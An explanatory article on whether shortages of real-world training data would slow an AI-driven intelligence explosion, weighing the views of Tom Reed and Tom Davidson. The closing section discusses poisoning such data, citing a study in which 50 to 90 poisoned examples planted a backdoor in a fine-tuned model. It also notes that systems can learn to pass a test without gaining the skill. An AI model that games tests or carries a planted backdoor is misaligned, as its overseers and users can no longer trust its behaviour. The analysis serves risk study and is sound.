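Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. A tenfold improvement would let the hospital halve the data term without the 45-year wait. There may be a lot of room to improve, since a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than self-driving cars have needed. But teenagers start with years of experience of the physical world.

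Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that better algorithms won't be enough to remove the limit. He disputes the idea that once AI systems can do AI research, they will quickly become better than people at almost everything without leaving the data centre. He thinks most skills require practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. The internet contains plenty of advice about running a company, but few records of every decision someone made while running one. He compares training on such advice to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. Programming is an exception because published code is the work itself rather than advice about it.

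On this view, a tenfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no examples to learn from. Reed doubts that simulation could supply the missing examples. Researchers in a data centre would struggle to build a realistic test of a skill they didn't understand, and their systems could learn to pass the test without acquiring the skill. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company can't know what customers will buy at a given price until it offers them the product.

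Some experience in the industry supports him. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits how fast his firm can work. Self-driving cars also took decades to develop, even though AlphaZero learned chess in hours. But these examples don't prove that every skill will be as slow to learn, and a driving mistake does far more harm than a mistake in most office work.

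### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, reaches a different conclusion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He divides data shortages into three types:

- **Quantity:** too few examples of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles.
- **Quality:** examples that teach the right skill, but not at a high enough standard.
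- **Coverage:** no examples of the skill at all, such as operating a particular factory machine.

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold back AI research much, because researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment. Reed's objection is mainly about coverage. Davidson replies that learning algorithms transfer well between tasks, even though trained models don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, was first used for text and later worked for images and sound. AI systems could therefore develop an efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, then use it to learn other jobs from a modest amount of real data.

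These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games to learn chess and tens of millions more to learn Go, and it had a perfect simulator for both. Davidson also points to people, whose ability to learn evolved long before modern jobs existed. People are better evidence that an algorithm can learn new fields from little data, because they learn many jobs from relatively few examples. But this doesn't show that AI systems will find an equally efficient algorithm quickly.

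Davidson expects data to slow the early stages. People can currently improve training data by collecting better work from human experts, but AI systems that surpass those experts will have to produce even better data themselves. They will also invent techniques that no human has written about, so they will have less material to learn from. He calls this a "paradigm tax". He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the rapid phase of AI research.

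Davidson argues that progress would still accelerate because the need for new data would slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose that successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, still getting faster. But if the first took no longer, the second twice as long and the third four times as long, every improvement would take 12 months. The conclusion therefore depends on how the need for new data changes as AI improves, which nobody has measured.

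### Where they part

Although their conclusions differ, Reed and Davidson both think that AI systems will need data from real jobs, and neither is confident that language models have become much more sample-efficient. Davidson accepts that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from better data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

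Davidson and Reed disagree about whether AI systems can develop a general learning algorithm before companies use them widely. Davidson thinks a varied set of digital tasks and a few real ones would be enough to choose a good algorithm. Reed thinks researchers can't tell which algorithm will work in the world without a varied set of real problems. They therefore expect different timescales. Davidson estimates that 1,000 people in each job could record 300 years of experience in about four months. Reed told Transformer that it would take months just to start recording, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays could add several years.

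Researchers could test the claim about transfer by developing a learning algorithm using only programming and mathematics, then measuring how many examples it needs to learn an unfamiliar job, such as operating laboratory equipment. If the algorithm needs a tenth as much data as current algorithms on the original tasks, a similar saving on the new job would support Davidson, while almost no saving would support Reed. The result would be convincing only if the researchers fixed the algorithm before choosing the new job.

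*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes another test, which would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Researchers would train models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new datasets, using the same compute budget each time. If most of the improvement came from the new data, forecasts that attribute past progress to better algorithms would be too optimistic.

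### Would slow data make progress easier to forecast?

If progress depends on slow real-world data, some dates become easier to predict. Both sides accept that some experiments take time, and Transformer's example is a 60-year wait to learn which medicines slow ageing. Forecasters could also track the number of workers that companies record or the number of robots they use.

These figures would give the earliest possible date, but not how capable the system will be. That is harder to judge if Reed is right, because benchmark scores could rise on schedule while real performance lags behind. The supply of data may be unpredictable too. Davidson thinks companies will sell access to their data or share it under exclusive agreements, but acknowledges that some may refuse. A few refusals could delay progress in an industry by years.

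Synthetic data may also make a model's loss harder to forecast. Kang and colleagues fitted a scaling law to runs with up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%, including for several mixtures of real and synthetic text. But *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) reports that improvement with such mixtures happens in three phases, with the trend changing between them. A forecast fitted to one phase could be badly wrong in the next.

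### Does the argument assume trustworthy data?

Davidson says an efficient learner could use "messy" data, as people do. We can reasonably expect such a learner to tolerate random mistakes, but not necessarily deliberate tampering. The main text of his essay discusses whether companies will share their data, not whether someone might poison or destroy it. His estimate of a few months therefore seems to assume that the recordings have mostly not been tampered with and will remain available.

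Small datasets would make this assumption more important. If each of the 1,000 workers recorded ten tasks a day for 80 working days, one dishonest worker would supply 800 examples. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same number might not work with recordings of jobs, but if a model can learn a job from fewer examples, it may also take fewer poisoned examples to corrupt it.

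Davidson suggests that an AI system could learn the skills specific to one role by following the one person who does the job. That person would then control all the training data. Davidson also notes that employees may resist their own replacement, which would give some of them a reason to record misleading work. Checking their recordings against those of someone else in the same role would help, but some roles have only one person.

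More efficient learning would make accidental loss less serious, at least when people can repeat the work. If a company needed only four months to record a job, it could replace lost recordings in another four. The hospital can't repeat its observations, so it would still have to protect its records.
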